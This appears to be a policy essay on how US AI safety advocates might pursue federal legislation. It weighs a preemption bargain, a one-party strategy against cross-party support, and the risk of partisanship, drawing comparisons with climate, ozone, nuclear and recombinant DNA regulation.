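AI as a whole is no longer an obscure subject, so it may be too late to keep its regulation low-profile. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports a poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though more people named other issues, such as the cost of living. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts 41 local ballot measures on data centers, 40 of which went against the industry. A technical provision on testing could still pass quietly inside a larger bill.

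### Trading preemption for federal rules

Before the midterms, *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, by Leicht, proposed a bargain between safety advocates and "accelerationists", who want AI to develop faster. Congress would override some state AI laws and in return pass federal safety rules for frontier models. Leicht argues that public concern about AI makes safety advocates stronger than accelerationists, and groups concerned with jobs or children stronger than both. Those groups helped defeat preemption in 2025 because each had state laws to protect. They would have little reason to risk their own bills for a clause on frontier models, so Leicht thinks safety advocates should settle while they still have influence.

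The federal rules would be narrow but strong, requiring at least some testing before release or lightly regulating the largest developers. The deal would preempt state laws on more subjects than those rules cover. That makes it attractive to industry, but safety advocates would be giving up protections that matter mainly to their allies. Leicht therefore wants the talks to begin in private, because advocates who negotiated and failed would have damaged their alliances for nothing.

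Congress made a similar bargain in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which gave the nuclear industry accident insurance in return for more openness about safety. But in the 1970s universities failed to get a federal law that would override local rules on recombinant DNA, even though many scientists were willing to accept federal regulation in exchange.

The first serious attempt at such a deal for AI was Obernolte and Trahan's draft of June 2026, which offered audits of the leading developers twice a year in return for a three-year freeze on state laws. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

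The bargain's preemption would also be more durable than its safety rules. Companies could ask a court to enforce preemption from the day it took effect, whereas safety rules need an agency willing to apply them. The Environmental Protection Agency's record shows how quickly a new administration can relax rules it dislikes. States could then be barred from regulating a risk that the federal government was ignoring. Congress could reduce this danger by making the preemption lapse whenever the federal testing program stopped operating, though industry would value such preemption less.

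Leicht first warned, in the essay on preemption, that a deal would be harder after the midterms. Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, later expected a short opportunity once the new Congress met in January 2027, because few members would still be content to do nothing. It would close around the end of that year, as presidential candidates looked for campaign issues. Leicht thought Trump would probably sign a bill with broad support, since a veto could hurt Vice President JD Vance's chances in 2028. That looks less likely since Trump dismissed AI's dangers as a "hoax" in September.

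### Giving companies a reason to agree

Maxwell and Briscoe's account of the ozone treaty suggests choosing rules that some companies can profit from. Leicht warns AI companies that if they resist every moderate rule, safety advocates will have to stir up public anger, and the companies will end up with harsher rules.

DuPont's support for limits on CFCs fits both arguments, because the company had profitable substitutes to sell and expected strict regulation if it did nothing. But the Trump administration relaxed the deadlines in the 2023 refrigerant rules even though manufacturers had invested in meeting them. Companies can help persuade Congress to pass a law, but they have less influence over a president who wants to attack a predecessor's record.

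For AI developers, the most obvious benefits of regulation are a single national standard and the assurance that competitors must take the same precautions. An audit that customers trusted could also help sell a model. But a rule that large companies like too much will look like protection from smaller rivals, as some Republicans already suspect. Robison's experiments also suggest that voters are less likely to follow their party's position if they think lobbyists wrote it.

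### The case for relying on one party

A party that owns an issue has a reason to spend its limited time in Congress drafting bills and holding hearings on it, because voters will give it credit. When both parties vaguely support something, each can safely neglect it, as they did with preparedness funding between outbreaks. Democrats passed the largest climate law in US history without any Republican votes, and in states they control, such as California, they can pass AI laws without waiting for Republican support.

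The case against seeking cross-party support is stronger if the most dangerous AI models arrive within a few years. A strict law repealed after four years could then prevent more harm than a weak one that lasts 40, because the strict law would be in force when it was most needed.

The midterms greatly encouraged supporters of this strategy. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded the next morning that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Gage reports that AI-focused political funds spent $72.3 million, including $44.4 million from groups that wanted more safety or tighter control of the industry. One of these groups, Tomorrow Together, won all six races it spent money on. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Democrats were winning almost everywhere.

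Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, published on December 1, that voters had backed AI guardrails and that Democrats couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Although she claimed the issue for her party, she also works with Republicans on it as the lead Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act. Her essay's series also included *Republicans can help America win the AI race safely*. For now, politicians in both parties want credit for AI safety, which is closer to the competition that produced Britain's climate law than to American climate politics.

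The main problem with a one-party strategy is Trump's veto. Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and 261 in the House. Even then, they would need four Republican senators to pass most bills, and 11 Republican senators and 29 House Republicans to override a veto. The Inflation Reduction Act is a poor model because it passed through reconciliation, which excludes most regulation. Until at least January 2029, a strong federal law will need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

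After that, a Democratic president and Congress might be able to pass a law without Republican votes, especially if they ended the Senate's 60-vote rule. But the next Republican government could undo it, and four years of protection is enough only if the danger comes within those years.

### Would a cross-party law be too weak?

Agreement often comes from removing whatever one side dislikes. Idaho's legislators agreed on their AI law only after dropping the requirement to prove that software was free of bias. The DNA screening bill that the House passed by voice vote imposes no requirements. The 1992 climate convention won the support of two-thirds of the Senate without binding limits on emissions. A weak law can do harm if it lets politicians say they have dealt with the problem.

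Some weak measures do grow stronger. The Montreal Protocol began in 1987 with a promise to halve CFC emissions, and within three years governments had agreed to end production. The climate convention was supposed to strengthen in the same way, but it never did in the United States, probably in large part because fossil fuels had no cheap substitute.

A modest AI law is therefore worth more if it makes later tightening easier. Mandatory reports of serious incidents could do this by giving Congress evidence it now lacks. The acid rain law of 1990 shows the risk of leaving no room to tighten, because it did not let regulators lower the emissions limit as evidence of harm grew. Cross-party support does not always mean a weak law. The FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans have sponsored, would let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model.

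### Is partisanship unavoidable?

Another view is that advocates can't prevent a partisan split, because in a two-party system any subject that matters enough to voters will become a party issue. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (March 2026) argues that Trump had already set the party lines on AI with his December 2025 order against state AI laws. No safety group could have stopped him from signing it. If this view is right, years of restraint would only leave advocates with fewer allies when the split came.

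Evidence on how far voters have already divided over AI is mixed. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes a study in which people's views on AI lined up closely with their existing politics. But *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* cites a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute in which supporters of mandatory safety standards outnumbered supporters of no regulation by about 10 to one, with negligible differences between the parties. Both could be accurate, since the poll asked about safety, while the policies PsyPost describes include job retraining and help for displaced workers, on which the parties have disagreed for decades. However, the AI Policy Institute campaigns for regulation, and it ran the poll before Trump and leading Democrats took opposite sides in September.

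An issue can be front-page news without dividing the parties, as the ozone hole and the dispute over recombinant DNA were. Leicht expects the 2028 primaries to politicize AI, but partly through fights within each party, with Hawley or Florida governor Ron DeSantis attacking Vance and left-wing Democrats attacking moderates. Those fights could make compromise difficult without making AI safety one party's cause.

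Partisanship also varies in degree. Nuclear power has had a partisan gap for decades, yet Congress still passes nuclear bills by huge margins. Keeping the gap on AI safety closer to 15 points than to 50 would be useful even if advocates could not close it. Heninger advises them to keep working with both parties after a split appears, because the gap on climate kept growing for decades.

### What silence costs

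Avoiding other causes can mean abandoning people who would have helped. One commenter on *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that distrust of the left led many safety-minded people to join AI companies, which then raced one another. The commenter believes that if these people had felt at home on the left, they would have been warier of commercial motives and would have worked against AI "on the public side". The commenter also thinks that one party ignores harms AI is causing now, and that it is wrong to court that party.

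Another participant replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, which makes the left an awkward ally for people who fear AI will become too powerful. Republicans would also hold the presidency until at least January 2029. Leicht adds that a minor member of a large coalition has little leverage. The main supporters of a child protection bill would probably drop a clause on frontier safety if doing so would save the bill.

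The defeat of preemption in 2025 suggests a middle course. Musicians, child safety groups, Republican governors and AI safety advocates all opposed the same provision without having to adopt each other's views. This kind of alliance is easier when the aim is to block a bill, because members can oppose it for different reasons, whereas to write a law they must agree on what it should say. A safety group can still decline to take a position on facial recognition or copyright without helping to defeat the groups that do, provided it doesn't trade away their state laws in a preemption deal.

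### How AI differs from the earlier cases

AI may leave governments much less time to act than climate change does. According to an article in Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future, the greatest risks from climate change lie decades or centuries ahead, while some AI experts expect catastrophic risks within several years. Governments took 13 years from the first warning about CFCs to agree on the Montreal Protocol. An AI law that took as long might arrive after the models it was meant to control. Having less time makes it more tempting to work with whichever party is ready to act, but it also makes the failure of a party-line bill more harmful, since there may not be time for another attempt.

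Regulating AI would require far fewer people to change what they do than climate policy does. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, observes that climate policy has to deal with billions of emitters, whereas a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. Some of those companies have asked for federal rules, which coal companies never did for carbon dioxide. In this respect AI resembles CFCs, but DuPont, which made CFCs, had another product to sell the same customers, while a company told to hold back its best model has no such substitute. AI companies disagree about regulation, and OpenAI's president has helped fund the campaign for light rules. The number of capable developers could also grow, which would make any agreement among them harder to maintain.

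AI's benefits also make it harder to keep regulation cross-party. The campaigner notes that nobody ever said fossil fuels would cure cancer. Opponents in either party can accuse a politician who votes to slow AI of delaying medical treatments.

Rivalry with China affected climate policy too, and in 1997 every senator who voted opposed a treaty that left developing countries without binding limits. But ignoring limits on AI might give a country a military advantage, rather than mainly the cheaper energy gained by ignoring limits on carbon dioxide, so senators are likely to demand firmer evidence that China is complying. The campaigner warns against assuming that China will never cooperate, since climate advocates long saw it as an obstacle and it now makes more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels. The essay also suggests that talk of a race may suit American companies that would rather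 avoid strict rules.

Finally, nobody has an agreed way to measure the risk from an AI model. The acid rain program worked because regulators could count each ton of sulfur dioxide, and a company knew exactly what it owed. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is 10²⁶ computing operations, which measures how much computation went into training a model, not how dangerous the model is. As training methods improve, models below the threshold could become as capable as today's models above it. Better measurement would make rules easier to write and harder to evade, but it might not bring the parties together. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air very precisely, and Republicans and Democrats still disagree about how much it matters.
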